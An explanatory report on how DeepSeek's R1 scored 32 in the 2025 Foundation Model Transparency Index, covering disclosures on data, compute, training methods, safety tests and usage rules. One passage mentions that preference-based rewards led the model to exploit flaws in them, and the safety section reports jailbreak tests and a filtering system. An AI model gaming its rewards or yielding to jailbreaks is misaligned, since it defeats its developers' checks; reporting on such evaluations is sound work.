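# DeepSeek's Score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index

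## How the index works and how DeepSeek came to score 32

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, scored 32 out of 100 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index and came eighth of 13 companies. The index assesses how much AI companies make public about their foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT published this third edition on December 9, 2025, and announced it the same day in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, 2025). The index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists DeepSeek as one of four companies new to the index.

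*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports an average score of 40.69 and a range from 14 to 95. One passage lists Meta in eighth place with 28 points, apparently from an earlier round of scoring. Meta's final score is 31, which puts it ninth, one point behind DeepSeek.

The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer owns and funds DeepSeek. The index scores each company on one flagship model. DeepSeek's was R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before answering. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, with open weights, which means anyone can download the model's 671 billion learned parameters.

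### How R1 grew out of V3

R1 did not start from nothing. DeepSeek built it on V3-Base, the raw form of DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model from December 2024. The team quotes DeepSeek's account of the process in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company report that gives the evidence and the reason for each of the 100 scores. (CRFM is Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which houses the index.)

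First came pre-training, in which the model learned to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across 14.8 trillion tokens of text. To turn the base model into V3, DeepSeek lengthened the stretch of text it could take in at once, then applied supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers). To make R1, it went back to V3-Base and took a different route:

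1. It fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand examples with long, written-out reasoning.
2. It ran reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning.
3. It sampled answers from the resulting model, kept the good ones, added V3's own training examples for things like writing and factual questions, and retrained V3-Base on the mixture.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning on prompts of all kinds.

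Material also flowed the other way. For V3's post-training, DeepSeek used reasoning examples that an internal version of R1 had generated.

Most of the facts about how R1 was made are therefore in V3's technical report. Someone who read only the R1 paper would learn about the last stretch of training but little about the text, chips and time behind the rest. The index team let the V3 report count, and it is among the sources for seven of the 11 points that DeepSeek earned for what went into the model.

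### What earns a point

Most measurement in AI tests what a model can do or how dangerous it is. Wan and colleagues measure the companies instead, because companies make the decisions that shape the models. They argue that the public needs information about companies' practices for corporate governance, competition and harm reduction. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published at the launch in 2023, made a more practical case, citing academics who rely on commercial models for their research, policymakers who have to write rules for them, and consumers who want to know a model's limits or seek redress.

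Stanford HAI distinguishes open models, whose weights are public, from transparent companies, which disclose significant information about their practices. Of DeepSeek's 32 points, one came directly from releasing R1's weights, and the technical files released with them helped earn a couple more.

The 100 questions, which the team calls indicators, fall into three domains:

- **Upstream (34 indicators):** what went into the model, including training data, computing power, training methods and cost.
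- **Model (30 indicators):** the model's basic properties, who can get access to it, its capabilities and risks, the measures against those risks, and the way the company releases and updates it.
- **Downstream (36 indicators):** who uses the model and for what, how the company watches for trouble after release, and which rules it sets for users and for the model's behavior.

Each indicator is worth one point, awarded only if the disclosure fully meets the written standard. The score is the sum of these points, so disclosing the full cost of building a model counts as much as disclosing a change log. For 2025, the team added 55 new indicators, derived 36 from older ones and kept only nine unchanged. It also made several of the standards stricter.

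Every indicator comes with a question, a note on what satisfies it and an invented model answer. The one on data size looks like this, with DeepSeek's result added:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | "Is the size of the data used in building the model disclosed?" |
| Standard | The company gives the size in suitable units (bytes, words, tokens, images), separately for each type of data, to one significant figure. The number covers data that went into training. It leaves out data that the company collected but never used, and data for testing the model. |
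| Model answer | 3 × 10¹² tokens of text, 1 × 10⁶ images and 5 × 10⁵ hours of audio |
| DeepSeek's disclosure | 14.8 trillion tokens for V3. For R1, about 800,000 fine-tuning examples with an average length of 5,000 tokens, which makes 4 billion tokens |
| Decision | One point: the two figures together give a precise enough total |

This standard is fairly modest, because "about 10 trillion tokens" would have met it at one significant figure. The example also shows why V3 has to count, since the 4 billion tokens specific to R1 are less than 0.03 percent of the total.

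Other standards are much stricter. The languages indicator requires a company to list every language that makes up at least 1 percent of its training text, give each share to two significant figures and explain how it identified the languages. DeepSeek's statement that it had expanded coverage beyond English and Chinese fell far short of this requirement.

A company can earn some points by stating that it lacks a safeguard. It earns the point on whistleblowers, for example, if it either describes its protection policy in some detail or states that it has none. The indicators on oversight bodies and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) work the same way.

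### From the invitation to the final score

In late April 2025 the team asked 23 companies to submit reports on their own practices, indicator by indicator. Seven did: IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta (Stanford CRFM, 2025). DeepSeek did not, and Wan and colleagues do not say whether it declined or never answered. They wanted to include it as a leading Chinese developer, so they compiled its report themselves, as they did for five other companies. The remaining ten dropped out. Companies that wrote their own reports could disclose new information in them, but for DeepSeek the team had to rely on what was already public.

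The team compiled the information in May and June by searching company websites, papers, model documentation and GitHub pages. It counted only DeepSeek's own publications and excluded press reports, which the company might never have confirmed. When a document existed only in Chinese, an author who speaks the language handled the relevant indicators. A Chinese speaker on the team also did an extra round of searches in case English queries had missed something.

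An AI agent using Anthropic's Claude 4 ran the same search in parallel. For each indicator, it received the question, the standard and the model answer. It could then make up to ten web searches, confined to DeepSeek's own sites and pages, and extract the text of any PDFs it found. It returned evidence, an explanation and a suggested score. The team reviewed the evidence and decided the scores itself.

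For DeepSeek, the agent found more than the people had on 11 indicators and missed something they had found on nine. On upstream indicators, it added information once and missed it four times; on the other two domains combined, it added information ten times and missed it five times. Wan and colleagues suspect that finding upstream facts requires close reading of a few long documents. The agent did worse than people at that, but it did well at picking up details scattered over many web pages.

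Extra evidence did not always earn DeepSeek extra points. The entry on web crawling, which has the format the team prescribed for the agent's findings, includes a GitHub thread in which someone asked for the name of DeepSeek's crawler and got no response. Because the indicator required the name, DeepSeek scored no points on it.

In July and August, two team members scored each indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4 percent of the 1,300 decisions across all 13 companies, the highest rate in any edition. They settled the other 138, an average of between ten and eleven per company, by discussion. Wan and colleagues give no separate figure for DeepSeek.

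Each company then received its draft scores and had a week for a first reply. Wan and colleagues name DeepSeek and Anthropic as the two companies that gave feedback at this stage without having submitted a report. They do not say what DeepSeek's feedback was or whether it changed the score. On average, companies gained 9.71 points in this phase. The acknowledgments name staff at ten companies who dealt with the team, none of them from DeepSeek.

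Two entries in the final company report seem to have been revised. In the last indicator, on commitments to governments, the evidence switches to the first person ("We also participated in...") and includes an argument that China relies more on formal legislation than on voluntary pledges, so pledges are a poor basis for comparing companies. This passage reads like DeepSeek's own reply, although Stanford CRFM does not label it as one, and it earned a point. In the indicator on training hardware, the evidence ends with a remark that DeepSeek gave no additional information on the R1 phase, yet the team's reason for the point includes 512 chips for R1, a number from the supplement to DeepSeek's *Nature* paper on R1. The team probably added the supplement after drafting the entry. It is unknown whether DeepSeek pointed it out.

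The team finalized the scores between September and December, and sent each company its finished report for a last check before publication.

### Where the 32 points came from

| Domain | DeepSeek's points | Points by subdomain |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 11 of 34 | Data acquisition 2 of 12, data processing 2 of 3, data properties 1 of 5, compute 4 of 9, methods 2 of 3, other resources 0 of 2 |
| Model | 14 of 30 | Model information 3 of 4, access 2 of 4, capabilities 2 of 4, risks 1 of 5, mitigations 1 of 5, release 5 of 8 |
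| Downstream | 7 of 36 | Usage data 0 of 5, impact 0 of 7, post-deployment monitoring 0 of 7, model behavior policy 3 of 4, downstream mitigations 0 of 5, acceptable use policy 3 of 5, accountability 1 of 3 |

DeepSeek met nearly half of the standards on the model itself, about a third of those upstream and fewer than one in five downstream. The downstream result did the most damage. This is the largest domain and the one where companies on average score highest, with 17.8 points, and DeepSeek got nothing at all in four subdomains that hold 24 points between them. (Wan and colleagues write that it scored in only two downstream subdomains. Their chart leaves out accountability, where it has a single point for its government commitments.)

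In 29 of the 68 entries where DeepSeek scored zero, the team recorded something related that DeepSeek had published but that fell short of the standard. For example, DeepSeek lets users like or dislike an answer and gives a contact address for complaints, but the indicator on feedback also requires a summary of what users report. In the other 39 entries, the team had nothing to record.

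## What DeepSeek disclosed about building R1

The first 46 indicators follow R1 from its raw data to its test results. DeepSeek earned 18 of its 32 points on them:

| Subdomain | Points | What earned them |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | 2 of 12 | Sources and purpose of synthetic data |
| Data processing | 2 of 3 | Filtering methods and their purposes |
| Data properties | 1 of 5 | Size |
| Compute | 4 of 9 | Training time, hardware, owner of the hardware, split of computing time |
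| Methods | 2 of 3 | Training stages and their objectives |
| Other resources | 0 of 2 | Nothing |
| Model information | 3 of 4 | Basic properties, architecture, base model |
| Model access | 2 of 4 | Open weights, agent protocols |
| Capabilities | 2 of 4 | Skills targeted in post-training, test results |

These disclosures are very useful to engineers who want to learn from R1, but they include almost nothing that would help a publisher find out whether its books are in the training data.

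### Training data

DeepSeek earned a point for the size of its training data but nothing for explaining where V3's 14.8 trillion tokens came from.

The indicator on acquisition methods lists seven possibilities: existing public datasets, web crawling, data from the company's own users, licensed data, new human work, model-generated text, and anything else. In the supplement to its September 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek states that it trained V3-Base only on "plain web pages and e-books", with no synthetic data. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., 2025), the company's own paper on the model, repeats this in an appendix that DeepSeek added in January 2026.

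The phrase describes kinds of documents, but the indicator covers how the company got them. E-books can come from an existing dataset, a crawl or a contract with a publisher. Stanford CRFM did not award the point because the statement does not distinguish crawled data from existing datasets, and because DeepSeek did not fully explain what data it added between V3 and R1. A DeepSeek policy page also mentions proprietary datasets obtained from outside providers under signed agreements, but it does not name the providers, so readers cannot tell whether those datasets included the e-books.

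DeepSeek scored zero on all of the next nine indicators, which cover specific details. These are the largest public datasets, the crawler's name, the use of customers' data and the notice given to them, the licensed sources and their payment, and the people who wrote or labeled data, including their instructions and working conditions.

DeepSeek has published partial information on some of these subjects. *DeepSeek-R1* states that some prompts for one part of R1's training came from users who had explicitly agreed to share their data. The team's entry on customer data quotes only the privacy policy. The paper's statement would probably not have changed the score, since it does not name the product those users were using. DeepSeek also says that human annotators rewrote some of the model's reasoning in a more natural style and checked machine-written imitations of that style. It does not say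 who employed them, where they worked or what they earned. A company can earn the point on working conditions by stating that it does not know them, but DeepSeek made no such statement.

DeepSeek was much more open about synthetic data, which earned it two points. Much of this data came from R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained from V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. DeepSeek used it to generate several solutions to each of a few thousand problems, kept the correct and readable ones, and used V3 to clean them up. These examples made the early stage of R1's training more stable, because reinforcement learning directly from a base model is unstable at first. Later, DeepSeek collected about 600,000 reasoning examples from a partly trained version of R1. The Index team's reason for awarding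 the point for disclosing the data's purpose mentions only the small first batch.

DeepSeek also volunteered that some of the crawled pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. It wrote that it had not deliberately included such text in the last phase of pre-training. The team's evidence includes this disclosure, which earned no points because it does not answer the question about methods.

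The two points for data processing look generous. DeepSeek wrote that it filters out personal information, hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible copyright infringement, and that it combines algorithms and manual review to reduce bias. The standard is disclosure of all the methods, but DeepSeek's description omits the removal of repeated text and test questions, which its technical papers mention. The team accepted that the "general methods and purposes" were clear but withheld the third point because DeepSeek had not explained how the filters work.

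DeepSeek gave its most exact subject breakdown for the smallest part of the data, the 804,745 fine-tuning examples. *DeepSeek-R1* lists the shares: 49 percent mathematics, 26 percent code, 22 percent general tasks such as writing, and a little over 1 percent each for science and logic. For the 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training text, DeepSeek wrote only that it had raised the share of mathematics and programming compared with its previous model. The indicator requires the share of each main domain to one significant figure, so a list such as "code 20%, news 10%" would have been precise enough. DeepSeek also said that English and Chinese make up most of the text, but it gave no percentages.

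DeepSeek received the last two zeros because it named no independent organization with access to the data and published no list that would let others reassemble it.

### Computing time

DeepSeek published unusually detailed figures for computing time, measured in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor, in this case Nvidia's H800, running for one hour. The V3 rows below come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and the rest from *DeepSeek-R1*. The last row is the total.

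| Stage | GPU-hours | Running time | Price at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | Under two months | $5,328,000 |
| V3 context extension | 119,000 | Not given | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | Not given | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | 198 hours | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | Not given | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | 80 hours | $82,000 |
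| Sum | 2,935,000 | | $5,870,000 |

To earn the point for training time, a company has to give both the running time and the hardware hours to one significant figure. "Under two months" is too vague, so the team calculated the number of days itself. DeepSeek reported that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on its 2,048 processors. Dividing 2,664,000 GPU-hours by 180,000 gives 14.8 trillion tokens, which would take about 55 days at that rate. Training took another 198 hours for R1-Zero and 80 hours for R1, both on 512 processors. That adds about 12 days, for a total of 67.

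Its total for hardware is 2.8 million GPU-hours, which seems slightly too low. The figure matches the sum of V3's pre-training (2,664,000 hours) and the R1 stages (147,000), which leaves out the 119,000 hours DeepSeek spent teaching V3 to handle longer texts. R1 almost certainly depended on that step, because V3 saw at most about 4,000 tokens at a time during pre-training, while R1-Zero generated answers of up to 65,536 tokens during its training. Adding V3's full 2,788,000 hours to the 147,000 gives about 2.9 million. DeepSeek keeps the point with either total, since both round to 3 million.

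The 67 days are machine time. They do not measure how long DeepSeek worked on R1, because they exclude the gaps between runs and all the experiments, including trials on a smaller model with older chips.

DeepSeek also earned a point for giving the type and number of its processors, and another for the words "our cluster," which were enough to show that it owned them.

Awarding DeepSeek the point for its split of computing time was lenient. The indicator covers how much computing power each team got, and the model answer gives percentages for safety, pre-training, post-training and infrastructure. DeepSeek gave hours by training stage, with about 91 percent of the total for pre-training and about 5 percent for the R1 stages. It didn't disclose how much computing time went to safety work, which is probably the most interesting number in the model answer. One argument for awarding the point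 is that many companies have pre-training and post-training teams as well as stages.

DeepSeek scored zero on energy, carbon emissions and water. A company that lacks this data can still earn the points by explaining that someone else, such as a cloud provider, holds it. A company that trains on its own cluster would find that hard to argue.

### Two near misses

DeepSeek scored zero on the indicator for compute used in the final training run because it did not publish the number of arithmetic operations, usually counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations). Stanford CRFM noted that an outsider could estimate this number from the GPU-hours with some assumptions about how fast the processors ran.

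There is also a route that needs no guess about speed. The calculation here is not DeepSeek's or the team's. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token. So:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs

The indicator requires a compute total for all training stages, to one significant figure, and accepts estimates. The usual rule gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations for pre-training. If the later stages used as many operations per GPU-hour, the total rises to about 3.6 × 10²⁴, which rounds to 4 × 10²⁴. They probably used fewer, because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, which tends to use processors less efficiently. An outsider can therefore get very close to the total but can't be sure of its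 first digit without a figure from DeepSeek.

The zero still looks strict, since the team awarded the point for training time after doing the arithmetic itself. The best justification is that the team calculated training time from DeepSeek's published numbers alone, while any estimate of FLOPs requires an outside assumption. That distinction is reasonable, but the written standard doesn't include it.

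DeepSeek also narrowly missed the point for the cost of building the model, although it published costs of $5.576 million for V3 and $294,000 for R1. Both figures are GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour, so they give no information beyond the number of hours. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the V3 figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and data.

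The team objected because DeepSeek had priced only computing time, not because it used market prices, which the example answer also uses. In that invented example, a model costs $200 million, of which the final training run accounts for $40 million. If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern, the published $5.87 million would be about a fifth of the real cost. There is no evidence that it did, but the example shows how misleading it can be to treat the cost of the final run as the cost of the model. This zero seems right. DeepSeek also scored zero on the indicator for total compute including research, for which it published no figure.

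### Methods and architecture

DeepSeek disclosed far more about its training methods than the index requires. To earn the two points DeepSeek received here, a developer must clearly list its training stages and describe what each one does to the model, for which one sentence per stage is enough. DeepSeek also published the algorithm, the reward rules and many of the settings.

R1's reinforcement learning is based on a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and each answer gets a reward. A mathematics answer, for example, gets 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Each answer then gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 answers are right, and only correctness counts, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong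 one about −0.6. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, with limits on how far the model can drift. Because the method compares answers within a group, DeepSeek does not have to train a second large model to predict how good each answer will be.

*DeepSeek-R1* adds details that other developers can use directly. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, even though this made it slightly worse at some tasks. In the last round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used rewards based on human-style preferences only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with these rewards led the model to exploit flaws in them. These details could earn DeepSeek no more than the same two points.

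The third methods point requires code that lets outsiders both train and run the model, though this need not be the code the company uses internally. DeepSeek released code for running R1 but none for training it.

DeepSeek earned a point for architecture because outsiders can rebuild the model's structure from the configuration file on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* also describes this structure, which R1 shares with V3. It has 61 layers, most of which have 256 specialized sub-networks called experts, with eight active for each token, plus one more that is always active. DeepSeek earned two more points for disclosing the model's basic properties and for naming V3-Base as the model it started from. It missed the fourth model information point because it gave no speed test on specified hardware.

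*DeepSeek-R1* names 18 core contributors and explains who led work on mathematics, code and the training system. DeepSeek did not provide an organization chart with headcounts, which the indicator on company structure requires.

### What came with the open weights

DeepSeek released R1's weights under the MIT License, which lets anyone run the model, study it and train it further with few conditions. The configuration file and the named base model make the weights much more useful.

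Someone who downloads R1's weights has the result of training on 14.8 trillion tokens but can't recover the list of data sources from them or repeat the training. This is normal for open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the information about data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The index's indicator on replicating data borrows from a definition by the same organization.

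The other points for access had little to do with model weights. DeepSeek scored zero on research credits and special access because it published nothing about either. It could have earned the point for research credits by stating that it gives no credits.

DeepSeek did earn a point for agent protocols, the most doubtful of its 18 points. Agent protocols are shared rules for how AI agents exchange messages with tools and with each other, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol. To earn the point, a developer must name each protocol it supports. The team cited a DeepSeek page on GitHub as evidence, but that page lists agent frameworks, which are software kits for building agents. A framework may use such a protocol, but the list does not establish that R1 supports one. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek lists the model's inability to use tools like search engines and calculators as a limitation.

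DeepSeek earned its two points on capabilities by naming the skills it worked on in post-training and publishing test results. The results cover 20 benchmarks, and R1 scored 79.8 percent on a 2024 American mathematics competition and 71.5 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions.

Those results are harder to check. The indicator on reproducing them requires open-source code and the prompts. *DeepSeek-R1* names the public prompt sets used for several tests, prints examples of others and gives the sampling settings. For the mathematics competition, DeepSeek averaged 64 attempts per question. But it did not release the code it used to run the tests, and it tested V3-Base with an internal system. Because the weights are public, outsiders can run their own tests on R1, which they can't do in the same way with a closed model, but they can't be sure they are repeating DeepSeek's tests.

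The last zero in this group is for train-test overlap, meaning test questions that also appear in the training data. A model may remember the answers to such questions. DeepSeek removed any training text that shared ten consecutive tokens with a test question or solution, which cut about six million texts in mathematics alone. It also admitted that this method misses paraphrased questions, so older benchmarks may still be affected. To earn the point, a company must report how much overlap remains for each benchmark, and DeepSeek gave no such figures. No other company earned this point either, according to Wan and colleagues.

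### Points that came from *Nature*

Five of the 18 points are based partly on the *Nature* paper and its supplement, which appeared about eight months after R1. Stanford CRFM refers to them for four of these points, which cover synthetic data sources, data size, training time and the split of computing time. The fifth point is for training hardware, and the information behind it includes the supplement's figure of 512 processors for R1.

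DeepSeek would have kept some of the five points without the *Nature* paper. The size of V3's training data is enough to give the total data size to one significant figure, and the original R1 paper from January 2025 already named R1-Zero as a source of synthetic data. DeepSeek might also have kept the hardware point based on V3's 2,048 processors, although the team would have had no hardware information for the R1 phase. The points for training time and the split of computing time depend more on the supplement, which gave the hours for R1's own stages. So perhaps two or three points came from the late publication.

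In this group, only the indicator on capability tests requires the company to publish at the time of release, so later disclosures can count toward the others. But someone deciding in January 2025 whether to build on R1 had less information than the score suggests. The *Nature* paper also added new safety material, and its supplement contains two of the disclosures that fell short of the index's requirements: the sentence about web pages and e-books, and the $294,000 cost figure.

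## What DeepSeek disclosed about risks, release and rules of use

The other 54 indicators cover R1's risks, its release and its use. DeepSeek earned 14 points on them:

| Subdomain | Points | What earned them |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | 1 of 5 | List of risks |
| Mitigations | 1 of 5 | Reinforcement learning for harmlessness |
| Release | 5 of 8 | Change log, roadmap, distribution channels, numerical precision, terms of use |
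| Usage data | 0 of 5 | Nothing |
| Impact | 0 of 7 | Nothing |
| Post-deployment monitoring | 0 of 7 | Nothing |
| Model behavior policy | 3 of 4 | Desired responses, system prompt, visible reasoning |
| Downstream mitigations | 0 of 5 | Nothing |
| Acceptable use policy | 3 of 5 | Prohibited users, prohibited uses, enforcement methods |
| Accountability | 1 of 3 | Commitments to government |

DeepSeek published many rules but hardly any measurements. The main exception is a safety report from September 2025, which came out too late to count for one indicator and seems to have been overlooked by the index team when scoring others.

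### Risks and mitigations

DeepSeek earned its point for listing risks with a policy page that names hallucination (false output that sounds plausible) as a limitation of the technology. The page also lists privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination under misuse. Its list does not include help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, both of which appear in the index's model answer. Stanford CRFM also quoted long lists of forbidden content from DeepSeek's terms, but those are rules for users and only weak evidence of what DeepSeek considered while building R1.

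DeepSeek earned the point for mitigations with a single technique. It wrote that its second round of reinforcement learning was meant to make R1 more helpful and harmless, and that it checked the model's reasoning as well as its final answers. According to the current version of *DeepSeek-R1*, the company collected 106,000 prompts with model-written responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe", trained a separate model to tell the two apart, and used that model's output as a reward. DeepSeek did not explain which of its listed risks this training addresses, so it did not earn the point for matching mitigations to risks.

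DeepSeek also scored zero for measured risks, outside testing, the effect of its mitigations, and the code and prompts needed to repeat such tests. It published no risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a company would delay or block a release. Seven companies published theirs, according to Wan and colleagues. DeepSeek also scored zero for protecting its weights against theft. That is a little odd, since it gives R1's weights away, but it would have earned the point by stating that it takes no such measures.

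### DeepSeek's safety report

The team said it gave DeepSeek a zero for disclosure of risk tests because the company provided no information. That was no longer true when the team finalized the scores, because DeepSeek had published a safety report in the supplement to its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

The report covers R1 both alone and behind a filter that DeepSeek calls its risk control system. The filter compares each user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to V3 along with 11 safety standards, and V3 checks whether R1's answer breaks any of them. The system can then withdraw the answer.

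For its main test, DeepSeek chose 28 topics, such as drugs, privacy violations and academic ethics. It wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each topic and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions across both languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o then classified each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. DeepSeek reports that these classifications matched human ones for more than 95 percent of the answers in a sample.

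DeepSeek then repeated the test with jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. It combined the questions at random with instructions from a collection of 2,232. The results, in percent of answers, were:

| Model | Unsafe, plain questions | Unsafe, jailbreaks | Refused, plain questions | Refused, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2 | 85.9 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
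| R1 with filter | 8.5 | 4.3 | 27.3 | 87.3 |
| V3 alone | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0 | 30.4 | 17.1 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 13.8 | 29.7 | 5.4 | 25.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 10.7 | 26.2 | 3.6 | 21.9 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 9.0 | 12.1 | 50.4 | 79.8 |

Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers more often than any other model in the comparison, and jailbreaks worked on it most of the time. The filter was very effective against jailbreaks, but mainly because it blocked nearly everything. Only about 8 percent of the answers to jailbreak prompts were safe without being refusals.

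DeepSeek's own summary in *DeepSeek-R1* is more favorable, rating the model's built-in safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. This is fair for plain questions and for a version of the test in 50 languages, where unfiltered R1 scored 74.2 percent and GPT-4o 75.2. It is not true of jailbreaks. DeepSeek also wrote that R1 does exceptionally well on questions about illegal behavior, yet 28.9 percent of R1's unfiltered answers to them were unsafe, the highest rate of any model tested.

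R1 did better on six public safety benchmarks, averaging 95.0 percent with the filter and 85.9 percent without it. The whole difference came from HarmBench, where R1 scored 89.3 with the filter and 35.0 without. DeepSeek blamed the low score without the filter on copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, which R1 failed to refuse. DeepSeek took the results for four of the six benchmarks from HELM, a public testing platform run by Stanford CRFM, which also houses the index.

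The zero for risk tests is still correct, because the indicator requires a company to test before release and publish the results at release. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, copied the HELM results in April and published the report in September. If it had published the same report in January, it would probably have earned the point, because the standard requires precise figures for most of the risks a company lists, and the report covers most of DeepSeek's list, though not hallucination.

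DeepSeek's zero for the effect of mitigations is also justified. The indicator requires results from before and after the safety measures taken in post-training, but DeepSeek measured the effect of a filter added to the finished model.

Two zeros for downstream mitigations are much harder to defend. One indicator covers protection against adversarial attacks, such as jailbreaks, in a company's own products. Its sample answer describes a chatbot with a second-stage content filter, which is very close to DeepSeek's system, but the team cited only a mention of safety monitoring in the privacy policy. The other indicator covers help for outside developers and accepts recommended practices. The team recorded nothing for it, although DeepSeek advises developers who run R1 to build a similar filter and publishes the full prompt for V3.

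Neither indicator requires publication at release, and the team used the same supplement to award points for training data and computing time. The team may have doubted that DeepSeek's own chatbot runs the filter, but it did not say so in its entry. With these two points, DeepSeek would have scored 34 and stayed in eighth place, but it would no longer have been the only company without a point for downstream mitigations.

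### Release

DeepSeek earned five points for release, including two that all 13 companies earned, for a change log and terms of use. Its change log is reasonably informative. For example, in the entry for the May 28, 2025 upgrade of R1, DeepSeek reports that the model's score on a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 70.0 to 87.5 percent.

DeepSeek clearly earned the point for quantization, which means storing a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory and time. Customers have reason to ask about it because it can change a model's answers. DeepSeek released the weights in an 8-bit format and said that its own service uses 8-bit numbers for matrix multiplication and 16-bit numbers for the core attention calculations, as in training.

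DeepSeek earned another point for disclosing its distribution channels, which are its own API (the interface that lets other software use the model) and two sites for downloading the weights, Hugging Face and ModelScope.

DeepSeek's point for disclosing a roadmap looks like a mistake. The standard requires approximate dates or version milestones. The evidence is the December 2024 announcement of V3, in which DeepSeek told readers to "look forward to multimodal support and other cutting-edge features". Multimodal models handle images or sound as well as text. The announcement gives no dates or version milestones for these features.

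The team was stricter about the stages of release. It found a preview of R1 in November 2024, the full release in January and the upgrade in May, but decided that these announcements did not establish the full sequence. DeepSeek also received no point for versioning. It labels versions by date but does not explain how it retires old ones or warns customers. This can matter because API customers request R1 as "deepseek-reasoner", and DeepSeek switched that name to the new version in May.

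### Rules for users

DeepSeek had several usage policies despite its low downstream score. Its terms of use forbid hateful and sexually explicit content, promotion of violence, exploitation of minors and instructions for crimes. A separate user agreement adds political rules, such as bans on content that subverts state power or undermines national unity. The terms for API customers exclude countries under comprehensive sanctions and anyone on a restricted-party list. DeepSeek earned the points for prohibited uses and prohibited users with these documents, and every other company earned those points too.

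DeepSeek earned a third point for its enforcement methods. It reserves the right to issue warnings, limit functions, suspend or ban accounts, delete content and report users to the authorities. The standard covers how a company detects, reviews and responds to violations, but the passage the team cited covers only the response. Citing the safety filter as well would have covered some of the detection and review.

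DeepSeek published no figures on how often it takes any of these steps, so it scored zero on enforcement statistics. It also scored zero on regional differences, because the team could not tell whether the rules vary by country. One of the filter's 11 standards requires answers to comply with local policies and laws, which suggests the rules might vary, but DeepSeek gives no examples.

All of these rules apply to the service that DeepSeek hosts. The weights come under the MIT License, which prohibits no uses:

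| | Hosted service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Long lists in the terms of use and user agreement | None |
| Commercial use | User agreement requires DeepSeek's permission | Allowed |
| Building competing models | User agreement forbids it | Allowed, including training other models on R1's output |
| Enforcement | Warnings, suspensions, bans | No DeepSeek account to suspend |
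| Safety filter | DeepSeek can run its own | Only if the person running the model adds one |

The team considered both arrangements when it gave DeepSeek the point for prohibited uses, since the indicator also accepts a policy without restrictions. This is fair as a measure of disclosure, because anyone can find out which rules apply. But the usage policy offers little protection against misuse by someone who downloads R1, and the downloadable version gave unsafe answers to 85.9 percent of the jailbreak prompts.

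*DeepSeek-R1* warns that further training of a public model could undo its safety protections. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) quotes the *Nature* paper as conceding that open release "introduces potential risks of misuse".

### Rules for the model

DeepSeek earned three of the four points for its policy on R1's own behavior. The strongest of the three is for showing users R1's written reasoning, which DeepSeek's API returns with the answer.

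DeepSeek received the point for desired responses because it stated that it trained R1 to be helpful and harmless. That statement is very general, but the standard requires only a clear description, so the point is defensible.

The point for the system prompt is more doubtful. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. To earn the point, a company must publish the full default text for at least one distribution channel and explain where it applies. The team's evidence is one line from DeepSeek's API documentation, "You are a helpful assistant." The line appears in a sample request, where developers put their own instructions, so it does not establish which instructions R1 receives by default in the API, let alone in DeepSeek's app.

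DeepSeek missed the fourth point, which requires a company to describe at least two of three kinds of model behavior: permitted, restricted and prohibited. The team again cited only the sentence on helpfulness and harmlessness. The filter's 11 standards are far more specific. For example, they prohibit advice on making weapons and on getting around network restrictions, and they allow gambling predictions only if based on objective analysis of public information. These standards might count as describing both prohibited and restricted behavior, so DeepSeek had at least an arguable case.

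### After release

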